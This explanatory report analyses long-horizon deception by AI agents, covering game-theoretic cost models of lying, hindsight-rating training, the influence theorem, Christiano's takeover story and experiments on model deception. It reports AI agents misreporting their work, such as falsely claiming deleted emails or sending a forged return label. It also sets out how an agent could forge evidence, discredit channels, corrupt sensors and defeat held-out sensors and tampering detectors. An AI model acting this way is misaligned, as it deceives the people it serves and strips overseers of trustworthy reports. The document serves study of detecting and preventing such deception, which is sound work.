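An alert client could foresee the December lie and ignore the December report. The agent would then have no credibility to protect in November, so the client should ignore that report as well. The same argument applies to each earlier month, back to January, so the client never has a reason to trust the agent. Game theorists call this backward induction, and it makes reputation seem worthless in any game with a known last round. But Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that even slight uncertainty about other players' payoffs can make building a reputation worthwhile in a game of finite length.

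Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who relies on another person's information without knowing that person's motives, and who can judge reliability only from actions. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly supplying accurate and valuable information. This gives even an adviser with hostile motives a reason to tell the truth for a while, and Sobel also describes when such an adviser benefits from using the resulting reputation to deceive.

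How much should a good record reassure the client? Suppose the client starts out thinking it equally likely that the adviser is honest or dishonest, and that a dishonest adviser would still tell the truth 80 per cent of the time. After ten true reports, the probability that the adviser is honest is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90

A dishonest adviser who gets this far can lie in the eleventh report to a client who trusts them much more than in January. If dishonest advisers always wait until the last month to lie, even this much reassurance is unjustified, because both kinds of adviser produce the same record for eleven months. The client should then still put the chance of honesty at 50 per cent.

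The best time to lie may come before the last month, because some occasions are worth more than others. Suppose a lie would bring a one-time gain G but would certainly be exposed, after which the agent would lose L in each of the k remaining months. The lie is profitable if G > kL. With L = 5, the gain has to exceed 30 with six months left, but only 5 with one month left. An agent might therefore stay honest about ordinary trades and lie in August, when the client sells a house and asks where to put the proceeds.

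Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, analyses the same decision for governments. Using a double agent or a cracked code to surprise an opponent usually risks exposing it, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for an event that may matter more. If an AI agent reasons this way, its honesty in low-stakes trials is weak evidence that it will be honest when more is at stake, because it would use those trials to preserve its credibility.

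A relationship with no end doesn't guarantee honesty either. Suppose a client gains 1 from acting on a true report and loses 3 from acting on a false one. Trusting the adviser is worthwhile if at least three in four reports are true. An adviser that gained from each successful lie and could commit to a fixed rule would want to lie in up to a quarter of its reports, while keeping the client's trust.

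Pei's *Trust and betrayals* studies a patient player who wants to win the trust of a series of short-sighted opponents but gains from betraying them. In that model too, the ideal commitment would include some betrayal, but a player who cannot commit always earns less than that commitment would bring. Best and Quigley's *Persuasion for the Long-Run* (2016) examines an adviser whose credibility depends on noisy evidence about what it knew in each period. Concern for future credibility can match the value of a binding commitment only when the best commitment is an honest one. Both results limit what an adviser can gain by deliberately mixing truth and lies, though neither implies that a patient adviser will always tell the truth.

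### Ratings after the consequences

A developer can collect the rating later, when the rater knows how things turned out, instead of lengthening the agent's horizon. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without waiting for real consequences. In its method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a world model simulates what happens after a person acts on an AI system's advice, and the rater sees the simulated outcome before giving feedback.

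Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let U(s) be the person's expected utility if the true state is s, given what they go on to do. Then:

- foresight value = Σ b(s) · U(s), where b is the person's belief after the conversation
- hindsight value = Σ P(s) · U(s), where P comes from the world model

The AI system can raise the foresight value by changing b. It cannot change P if the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input. A false claim can then affect the hindsight value only through what the person does, such as buying the wrong product.

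Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. The customer's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

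Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. If the chatbot claims that one does, and the customer is 90 per cent sure of this and thinks the price is the lowest available, the foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so the lie gets a higher rating in foresight. In hindsight the purchase is worth −1, so the honest answer gets the higher rating. The trained chatbots behaved similarly. In an example from the paper, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two of the products had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

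In this training, a larger language model played the customer, supplied the ratings in place of humans, and served as the world model. With immediate ratings, simulated satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the shopping chatbots on 200 people, with ten people per chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Each participant questioned one chatbot through a menu of prepared questions and answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. All participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

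| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots' first ratings barely differed, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either one. Yet people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. First ratings correlated significantly with true utility only for the other chatbot.

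The shopping training also had some effect on other tasks. On one set of tests for made-up information, the average score rose from 0.44 for the original model to 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings, and fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ones. The changes are small but go in the direction Liang and colleagues predicted.

Hindsight would also change the ratings in the CUDA example of Lang and colleagues. A user who tries to run a program that needs CUDA soon discovers that the installation failed, even if the log omitted the error. If the user learns only that the installation failed, they value the failure at −4. The policy of discarding errors then scores 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, the same as normal logging, so the agent neither gains nor loses by hiding the failure. The policy's score falls to its true value of 3 only if the user also finds out that the agent suppressed the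 error messages.

### Consequences the person never sees

In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating. If a chatbot falsely told a customer that no television in the shop had 8K resolution, and the customer left without buying one, the customer would never learn the truth. Ratings collected this way would not discourage that lie. Buyers were also not shown whether a cheaper product would have met the same requirement, although the researchers counted that difference in their measure of true utility.

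The savings client could make a similar mistake over decades. Suppose the agent puts $100,000 into a fund that returns 5 per cent a year, and falsely tells the client that a similar fund returning 6 per cent is closed to new investors. After thirty years the client has about $432,000 and may be delighted. The other fund would have produced about $574,000, which is $142,000 more. The client's account statements are all accurate, but the client can't learn about this loss from them or from the final balance.

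A simulation can do better than ordinary experience here, because a developer can show raters facts that a real customer would never discover. Liang and colleagues tested a version that gave the rater full information about the outcome, and it aligned satisfaction with true utility. They could do this because they had created the products and had a complete list of their features. Nobody has such a list for advice about a thirty-year investment, so the world model has to predict the results. Liang and colleagues caution that a simple query to the model may not capture complicated long-term effects.

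They also argue that the AI system has no incentive to distort the world model's mistakes, because its output doesn't influence them. But the system can still learn to exploit existing mistakes. If the simulation regularly leaves out the fees on a certain type of fund, training will favour recommending those funds, and the raters will be satisfied with outcomes that no client would actually receive.

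Real ratings have a different weakness when the agent controls part of the evidence. A savings agent that handles the client's mail can decide which consequences the client sees, however long the developer waits before asking for a rating.

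## Why can a deception that shuts out contrary evidence escape that check?

A savings agent that handles the client's mail may be able to prevent exposure, not just delay it. If everything the client sees is equally likely whether the agent's reports are true or false, the client cannot learn whether the reports are true, however long they watch.

### Evidence that leaves a belief where it was

Bayes' rule gives the effect of an observation o on the odds that a claim is true:

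odds after o = odds before o × P(o | claim true) / P(o | claim false)

Suppose the client is 90 per cent sure that the account holds the reported 105,000 dollars, which makes the odds 9 to 1. The agent intercepts the bank's letters and, whenever the balance is lower, sends a forged letter that states 105,000 dollars. A letter stating that amount then arrives 99 per cent of the time, whether the report is true or false. A client who knows that the agent would do this should multiply the odds by 0.99/0.99 = 1 for each letter. After ten years of monthly letters, the odds are 9 × 1¹²⁰ = 9, and the client is still 90 per cent sure.

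More trusting clients are misled more. If they think a matching letter would follow a false report only half the time, each letter multiplies their odds that the money exists by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. After three forged letters, they are 98.6 per cent sure that the missing money is there.

The agent's control must be nearly perfect to sustain the deception. If each month's evidence is 10 per cent more likely when the report is false than when it is true, the first client's confidence falls from 90 to 50 per cent in about two years. If the evidence is only 1 per cent more likely, the same fall takes more than 18 years.

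The most direct way to get such control is to take over the channels that carry the evidence. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives the example of an AI system whose plan makes the cameras show happy people whatever is really happening. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where a system subverts several measurements at once to fake a good result. For one of its datasets, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target by a deadline. In one story, an auditor can look at the bank's website, call the bank or analyse the transactions, and the AI plans to forge the website, obtain a security certificate for it, send the auditor a misleading email, and invent a network of transaction records.

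An agent that can't reach a channel can try to discredit it. In the earlier example, a warning that the bank's letters often leave out recent gains kept the client 82 per cent sure of the false figure after a letter stating 90,000. How long the warning works depends on how the client understands it. If the client thinks each letter has a separate 50 per cent chance of being wrong in this way, a second letter lowers their confidence to 70 per cent and a fourth to 37 per cent. If the client instead thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the bank's system makes this mistake every time, a hundred letters are hardly better evidence than one, and their confidence stays at 82 per cent. A single warning that covers all future evidence is therefore much more useful to the agent than a separate one for each letter.

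A client who doesn't want to check won't see contrary evidence, even if it is freely available. Suppose a trip to the bank costs the client $50 worth of time, and catching a false report would save them $2,000. If they are 90 per cent confident that the report is true, the trip is worth 0.1 × 2,000 = $200, so they should go. After three forged letters have raised their confidence to 98.6 per cent, the trip is worth only $28, and a sensible client stays at home. The agent could also make checking more tedious, or encourage the client to see it as a sign of anxiety.

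### What total deception costs

Forging letters and answering calls in the bank's name take effort that a simple false report does not. Let C be the one-time cost of setting up the deception and m the monthly cost of keeping it going, in the same units as the agent's monthly gain g. If exposure is impossible, the deception beats honesty over a horizon of H months when

H(g − m) > C, or H > C/(g − m)

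With C = 20, g = 1 and m = 0.5, it breaks even at 40 months and pays from the 41st.

To allow for exposure, we can return to the earlier model of a lie, replace g with g − m, and subtract C:

V(H) = (g − m + L) · [1 − (1 − p)^H] / p − H · L − C

As before, p is the chance of exposure per month and L is what the agent loses in each month after it. The formula also assumes that:

- the set-up is instant, always works and goes unnoticed;
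- the agent pays for upkeep only while the client remains deceived;
- the chance of exposure never changes;
- an honest agent scores 0 and never comes under suspicion.

With p = 0.001 and L = 5, this becomes 5,500 × (1 − 0.999^H) − 5H − 20. The value is −0.12 at 57 months and 0.08 at 58. It reaches a peak of 3.7 at 96 months, falls to 0.08 at 134 and is negative from 135. Total deception is therefore worthwhile only for horizons of 58 to 134 months, or roughly five to eleven years.

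The upper limit exists because the risk of exposure builds up. An extra month brings 0.5 if the deception has survived and costs 5 if it has not, so it loses on average once the chance of earlier exposure passes 1 in 11. The range of profitable horizons depends heavily on p:

| Chance of exposure per month | Horizons at which total deception pays, in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41 or more |
| 0.0001 | 41 to about 1,890 |
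| 0.0005 | 46 to 340 |
| 0.001 | 58 to 134 |
| 0.002 | none |

With these costs, total deception stops paying at any horizon once p exceeds about 0.0012.

The ordinary lie had no set-up cost, a 20 per cent monthly chance of exposure, and the same g and L as total deception. Suppose the agent must choose at the start between that lie, total deception with p = 0.001, and honesty. The ordinary lie is best for horizons of one or two months, honesty from 3 to 57 months, and total deception from 58 to 134 months, after which honesty is best again. A developer who lengthens the horizon from one month to one year therefore removes the incentive to lie, but lengthening it to ten years creates an incentive for a much worse deception. Longer horizons favour total deception only if exposure is very rare, because otherwise the eventual penalty outweighs the gains.

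An agent that discounts later months by a factor γ shows the same pattern. The ordinary lie stops benefiting the agent when γ exceeds 0.5. Total deception with no risk of exposure benefits it if (g − m)/(1 − γ) > C, which here requires γ above 0.975. An agent with γ between those values has no incentive for either kind of deception.

Carroll and colleagues give an example with a similar window. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the rewards turn negative. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps.

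### A theorem about lasting influence

When the deception is never exposed, the agent takes a fixed loss and makes a lasting gain. This is an instance of a more general pattern, and Carroll and colleagues prove a result about it for agents that can change how a person judges what happens. They use the term *cognitive state* for everything that affects those judgements, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. The agent's objective scores each step by the standards the person has at that step.

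Their Theorem 1 applies under these conditions:

- The numbers of states, actions and cognitive states are finite.
- The person has two possible cognitive states, natural and influenced, and starts in the natural one.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The person becomes influenced only if the agent takes a particular action in a state that it can reach.
- The change is irreversible.

Let r_I be the highest average reward per step that the agent can achieve in the long run after influencing the person, and r_N the highest it can achieve without ever doing so. If r_I is greater than r_N, then every optimal policy influences the person whenever the horizon is long enough.

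The proof compares every policy that never influences the person with one that does so as quickly as possible and then collects r_I. Influencing the person may sacrifice a lot of reward, but that loss is fixed, while the advantage of r_I over r_N accumulates at every step. Over a long enough horizon, the total advantage therefore exceeds any finite loss. In the savings example, the advantage per step is g − m and the loss is C.

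The theorem applies only to irreversible deception. A client who discovered the truth would return to judging the agent by accurate beliefs, so the theorem doesn't cover a deception with even a small chance of discovery each month. It also doesn't cover the clickbait example, where r_I is not greater than r_N because disillusioned users give lower rewards than users who trust the recommendations.

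### How Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the incentive with Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and if the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. His ratings of the two actions depend on his state when the system acts:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
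|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

A system that always does nothing earns 10H over H steps. One that always shows Bob conspiracy theories loses 100 at the first step, because he still objects to them, and earns 100 at every later step. Its total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200

- Over one step, influence scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10.
- Over two steps, the scores are 0 and 20.
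- Over three steps, they are 100 and 30.

So influence is optimal for any horizon longer than two steps, because Bob's original objection counts only once, while his later approval counts at every step.

The example does not meet the theorem's conditions, because Bob's conversion is reversible. However, the system never has a reason to reverse it. A reversible false belief can therefore last if the agent keeps reinforcing it and benefits from doing so.

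A defender of this objective might reply that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is best for him. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes Bob's natural and influenced selves rate on the same scale and that adding their ratings makes sense. The defender could also say that if Bob strongly objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should rate the first exposure much lower than −100. To deter the system over H steps, he would have to rate it below −(90H − 100), which is −980 for twelve steps. But the influenced Bob could also adjust his ratings to get his way, and neither self would have a reason to stop.

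In a further example, the system influences a person even though both their natural and influenced selves would prefer that it do nothing. The natural self rates doing nothing at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates them at 25 and 20. Yet a system that influences the person at every step earns 20 per step after the first, compared with 5 for one that never does. Similarly, a savings client might be happier while deceived but still, whether deceived or not, prefer an agent that didn't deceive them.

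Harmful and helpful influence can have identical rewards in the model. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for Bob and for Diana, a tired user whose AI personal trainer nudges her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge at first and welcomes it once she has more energy. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happens to Bob, but the rewards give no basis for that distinction. One difference is that Bob's later approval rests on false beliefs, which the designer would need to represent separately.

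### A society that penalises every deception it discovers

Christiano, who helped pose the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, has written a story about the total deception of a whole society. AI systems take over investment, manufacturing and defence, and their work becomes too complicated for people to evaluate directly, so people judge it by its results: whether their accounts grow, the products are good, and cities stay safe in war games.

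In one early failure, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report a good quarter when it had no revenue. In a third, during a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupted communications indicate that all is well.

People respond sensibly by penalising an adviser if its profits later turn out to be fraudulent, correcting the factory's score when an audit changes, checking the city by satellite, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later, and for a long time this works. The society keeps extending this check, which removes the reward for short-lived deception.

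But AI systems also build and maintain the new sensors, and people gradually lose the ability to understand them. Some AI watchdogs learn to raise alarms, but they can produce a frightening story about anything, and people can no longer tell which warnings are real. Eventually the machines corrupt all the sensors at once, so no report ever shows a problem. They also seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

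The systems in the story pursue what their training rewarded, which was good reports, both now and later. They have no hidden goal that conflicts with that training. Penalties for discovered deception discourage any deception that people will eventually discover, but not total deception, which shuts out the evidence that would expose it. As the systems become more capable, total deception becomes the only kind that still increases their reward.

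Christiano's story assumes that alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and things turn out worse than he expects. He puts it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The story also depends on people being unable to understand how the sensors are corrupted, even when other AI systems point out the dangers. If an inspector AI could earn a reward by explaining the plot in terms people could follow, the plot would probably fail. Christiano considers the assumption that an inspector couldn't do this one of the most pessimistic in the story, and he thinks people would probably have more time to find a solution.

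### Independent and held-out sensors

Collecting evidence from more sources makes deception harder when the agent's attempts to fool each source succeed or fail independently. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of fooling any one camera, it then fools ten cameras 35 per cent of the time and fifty cameras only 0.5 per cent of the time. This calculation doesn't hold if one trick works on every camera. A thief who replaces a diamond with a good fake fools every camera in the room, so if that trick is available 5 per cent of the time, extra cameras cannot reduce the risk below 5 per cent. Different kinds of sensor, such as a camera and a scale, help more than many copies of the same one.

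A *held-out sensor* is one whose readings the developer keeps out of the agent's training and objective. If the agent's score depends on camera A but not camera B, the agent gains nothing by fooling B. If fooling B takes any extra effort, the agent has a reason not to do it, and a disagreement between the cameras would then reveal the tampering with A.

This check works best as an alarm that the developers hope will never go off. If they adjust the agent after each alarm until the two cameras agree, an adjustment might stop the tampering or extend it to camera B, and the cameras would agree either way. Each round of adjustments therefore makes agreement weaker evidence of honesty, particularly if the developers aim only to remove the disagreement.

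The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a related way to use held-out sensors when training a reporter to answer questions about what is happening. The developers show the extra readings to the people who supply the training answers, but do not ask the AI model to predict them. Training might then produce an improved human simulator, which could work out that the extra sensors exist, predict their readings, and report what a person would conclude from the complete set. It might find the sensors directly or infer their location from the developers' past behaviour, and it wouldn't need to be certain about them.

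A reader replied to the Alignment Research Center that developers control the training data, so they could train the agent only on data from before they installed the sensors and leave out any record of their plans. This would make the sensors harder for the agent to anticipate, although a capable system might still guess where a sensible person would put a camera.

Another proposal is to ask a model what a sensor would have shown if someone had installed it. People could then check thousands of hypothetical cameras. But the Alignment Research Center points out that an agent might search for cameras and tamper with every one it finds. It would then have tampered with a hypothetical camera too, so a model that correctly predicts the camera's reading would predict the faked image.

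People could also investigate afterwards by having a second AI system propose experiments that would reveal a deception. These experiments fail if the agent controls the instruments that record the results or the equipment that carries them out. The second system could also propose an "experiment" that fakes evidence of tampering where there was none. One response is to trust only quick experiments, on the assumption that revealing real tampering takes less work than faking evidence of it. The Alignment Research Center describes a case where this rule fails, in which tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to undo. An agent that spent 200 steps on tampering leaves a deception that 10 steps can reveal. One that spent 1,100 steps leaves a deception that takes 100 steps to reveal, which is no faster than faking the evidence from scratch, so the rule would miss the more thorough deception.

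A fourth idea relies on the similarity between covert tampering and clumsy tampering. If a small change to the agent's plan would make the camera show something impossible, people could recognise the original plan as suspicious too. But some plans may stop working entirely when changed slightly. In an extreme example, the agent first installs a device that will cut its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it has fixed in advance. Any change to those actions then shuts the agent down, so no visible tampering occurs.

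The Alignment Research Center claims only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Their possibility means the defences aren't guaranteed to work, but a defence can still make total deception harder and exposure more likely. In the cost model, raising p from 0.001 to 0.002 is enough to remove the incentive.

Developers may also be able to detect tampering from the AI model's own knowledge of it. Roger and colleagues built four datasets to test this. In one, short programs put a diamond in a virtual vault, and a "robber" and a "protector" then change the vault's contents or code. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the functions that report shininess and the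 description, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

The detector learns from a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which they are sometimes wrong. The untrusted cases aren't labeled to show which involve tampering. The detector's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. The techniques Roger and colleagues tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable performance. The test was also artificial, since the researchers created the discrepancies themselves instead of training an AI system to tamper.

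A detector of this kind works only if the model represents the difference between a real success and a fake one. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the possibility that it does not. A system might predict that a camera will show smiling people without representing whether the people are really there or something has tampered with the camera. It could not then report which was true, even if it were honest.

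### Is total deception too expensive to be realistic?

A sceptic can object that no human or machine could keep up such a deception for long. The savings client talks to friends, files tax returns and sees other people's statements. The agent has to keep all these sources consistent, and each new contact is another chance to make a mistake. If ten independent sources each have a 0.001 chance per month of exposing the agent, the combined chance is almost 0.01, far above the level at which total deception can be worthwhile. To keep the combined chance at 0.001, the agent would have to reduce the chance from each source to about 0.0001.

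Setting up the deception is also risky, because the agent has to interfere with channels that still work. Suppose the probability of exposure during set-up is q and there is no risk afterwards. Each month of the horizon then adds 0.5(1 − q) − 5q to the average score, which is negative if q is above 1/11. With a 10 per cent chance of exposure during set-up, total deception therefore leaves the agent worse off at every horizon.

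This argument is strong for an agent that begins with little access, but some agents may have most of the necessary control from the start. People already have reasons to let an assistant read their mail, summarise the news, answer their calls and prepare their accounts. A client who does this hands over the channels voluntarily, so the agent needn't risk exposure by seizing them. If this reduced C from 20 to 2 and m from 0.5 to 0.1, with p still at 0.001 and L at 5, total deception would serve the agent better than honesty for horizons from 3 to about 339 months. Since the ordinary lie does so at one and two months, no gap would remain between the two ranges, and honesty would be the agent's best policy only for horizons of more than about 28 years.

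In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives a reason to expect this dependence to grow. AI systems could make the world harder for people to understand if they think quickly, work in large numbers and have seen far more data than any person. Today, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand the field it works in, but Christiano expects AI to take over much of that work too. People would then rely on AI systems both to act and to explain what those actions had done.

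Mediating what a client sees does not give an assistant full control over it. The client can still open a letter that the assistant has summarised, and a second assistant from another developer might contradict the first. Much depends on whether p falls along with the costs. A client who uses one assistant for everything and never looks at an original document lowers both, but occasionally visiting the bank in person, at a time the agent can't predict, keeps p well above the level at which total deception is worthwhile.

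## What have experiments found about deception by language models over long interactions?

Much like the savings client, someone who gives a language model a long task sees reports but little of the work behind them. Most experiments on such reports are simulations in which one language model does the work, and others usually play the person and decide which statements are deceptive.

### A consultant and its supervisor

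*LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consultant working for a start-up. One model, the performer, had to complete 14 tasks in order, from estimating the size of the market to writing a launch plan, and each task built on earlier ones. A second model, the supervisor, read each attempt, gave feedback, and updated its scores for trust, satisfaction and comfort. The performer moved on once satisfaction was high enough, or after three attempts. Random events put the performer under pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless they received a report within two weeks. Afterwards a third model, the auditor, read the whole record and decided which attempts were deceptive.

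Eleven models each played the performer in 20 runs. The auditor marked 21 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts as deceptive, 25 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 64 per cent of GPT-4o's and 79 per cent of DeepSeek V3's (March 2025 version). Most of the deception was invented information, while omission and evasive wording were less common. Pressure generally increased deception in the two models examined for this, but GPT-4o deceived less under the most extreme pressure, where it tended to remind itself to be honest. All eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

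Some false statements resulted from earlier failures. The supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to specify the round when citing a document, but the model kept getting the citations wrong and began to claim that it had "internalized" the requirement. An auditor with access to the whole record found 7.1 per cent more deception than one that saw only the step after each event. Checking one report at a time would therefore miss some cases, but not most.

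Models that deceived more also earned less trust from the supervisor. An agent whose objective penalized lost trust would have a reason to be honest, but the experiment did not train the performers on the supervisor's trust. It measured how often existing models deceive when prompted in this setting, so it does not show whether such training would make them stop deceiving. The link with trust may also have another cause, since a weak model might do poor work, which lowers trust, and also invent figures to fill the gaps.

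Xu and colleagues argue that short tests miss deception that emerges over time. They point out that GPT-4o's deception rate was only 29 per cent on DeceptionBench, which they class as a single-turn test. But DeceptionBench and their own test use different tasks, so something other than length could explain the difference.

### Agents that report on their own work

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on everyday tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Amazon, Spotify and other apps. They made 477 versions of 257 tasks with some added pressure, such as a corrupt file or a notice claiming that the rules forbid part of the task. An honest response was always possible. Runs averaged 16 turns.

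Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each run with three votes. It compared what the agent told the user with what the agent had seen and done by that point. It did not count honest failures as deception, and it recorded whether the agent later corrected a misleading statement.

| Model | Runs with a clear verdict, out of 477 | Share of these judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 459 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 468 | 16.5% |
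| GPT-5.6 Sol | 414 | 15.0% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 465 | 14.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 466 | 12.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 465 | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 466 | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 405 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 472 | 0% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is uncertain because the judge found 7 of its runs deceptive but reached no clear verdict on 72 others. If those 72 were also deceptive, the rate would be 17 per cent. Only five of Claude Opus 5's runs lack a verdict. Every run in the table included some pressure, so the rates alone don't show how much of the deception the pressure caused.

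In one task, the user wanted to return a cabinet and have the email with the return label forwarded to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so, while another created a text file with the original label's filename, emailed it to the friend and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received a higher score for completing the task, so training on that score would favour the forgery.

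In another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search quota while trying to clear out a Gmail account. It deleted nothing but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The user could discover the false report by opening the inbox, but the run ends when the agent reports. A score that covers only the run therefore excludes that discovery, just as the savings agent's twelve-month objective excludes whatever follows a lie in December.

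Longer runs did not consistently contain more deception. When the researchers limited searches, several models kept working for many turns but seldom misreported the result. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived the user after receiving an official-looking notice at the start. They reran the tasks with the notice delivered later. When it arrived at turn 2, the model deceived the user in 12 of 23 runs. An early notice may shape the agent's plan more than a late one. But the researchers had picked tasks on which the model had already deceived the user once, so chance alone would probably have produced some drop.

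The researchers also tried to detect deception by replaying the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and training a simple classifier on its internal activity. For false claims in Gemini's runs, the classifier scored a random deceptive run above a random honest one 98 per cent of the time. But with a threshold that raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of harmless turns, it caught only 57 per cent of the deceptive runs. If false alarms occurred independently, an honest run of 16 turns would have a 28 per cent chance of being flagged. The classifier also can't show what the deceiving model believed, because it uses the activity of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes a transcript that another model produced.

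### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

A low rate of deception in one model may not carry over to the next version. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was also better at completing complex tasks.

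The press coverage gives no rates and few details of the tests, so we can't compare these findings with those of Zhang and colleagues. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that OpenAI will look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. How well this training works will depend on whether the scoring detects the false reports.

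### Measuring what the listener ends up believing

The judges in these studies assessed what the agent said. Abdulhai and colleagues, who introduced belief misalignment, measured what the listener came to believe. Suppose a conversation concerns several facts, and φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false. If the listener gives it probability bᵢ, their total error is

error = Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ|

and the speaker's score is

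belief misalignment = (error after the conversation − error before it) / number of the speaker's messages

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance it has one. After two messages from the seller, the buyer is 90 per cent sure it has one. The error has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, so the score is 0.4/2 = 0.2.

The formula lets a true statement cancel out a lie. If the seller also truthfully convinces the buyer, to the same degree, that the house is spacious, the buyer's error on that point falls by 0.4 and the total score is zero. A seller who leaves an existing false belief alone also scores zero. The final distance from the truth would reflect the savings client's overconfidence, but the formula subtracts the client's earlier error, so the score does not.

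Abdulhai and colleagues tested eight models in four kinds of conversation: a house sale, nutrition advice, a charity appeal and bargaining over objects. Another language model played the listener, and a model estimated the listener's beliefs. The speakers were not instructed to deceive, but a language-model judge classified about 26 per cent of their turns as deceptive. Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the size of the change in belief, and between 0.58 and 0.67 with measures based on individual statements. The difference between the first two correlations is small for a sample of this size.

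Instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow instructions and often includes RLHF, had mixed effects. For Llama 3.1 70B, it raised misalignment (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.20 to 0.67 in the house sale but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 in nutrition advice. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the untuned model may have been unable to engage fully in the strategic side of selling a house.

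They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on whole house-sale conversations, using several methods:

| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of a filtered set of conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning for low misalignment, best method | 0.40 | 0.11 |

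The best method reduced misalignment by 78 per cent. Task reward also fell by about a quarter, but the model trained only for task reward scored no higher, so the fall may come from the training methods rather than from greater honesty. Imitating filtered conversations halved misalignment with almost no loss of task reward.

Asking models to be honest was less reliable. Llama 3 70B had a misalignment of 0.75 when instructed to be truthful, the highest in the comparison.

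The training requires a complete list of the true facts. The researchers had one because they invented the houses, just as Liang and colleagues could reveal every feature of their invented products. The training also relies on a buyer who believes most of what the seller says, so the result may not hold for a more suspicious buyer.

### Training on users' ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model is rewarded for pleasing its users. They used Llama 3 8B, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model held many conversations, other language models simulating users rated them, and the researchers trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst. They then repeated the process with the updated model.

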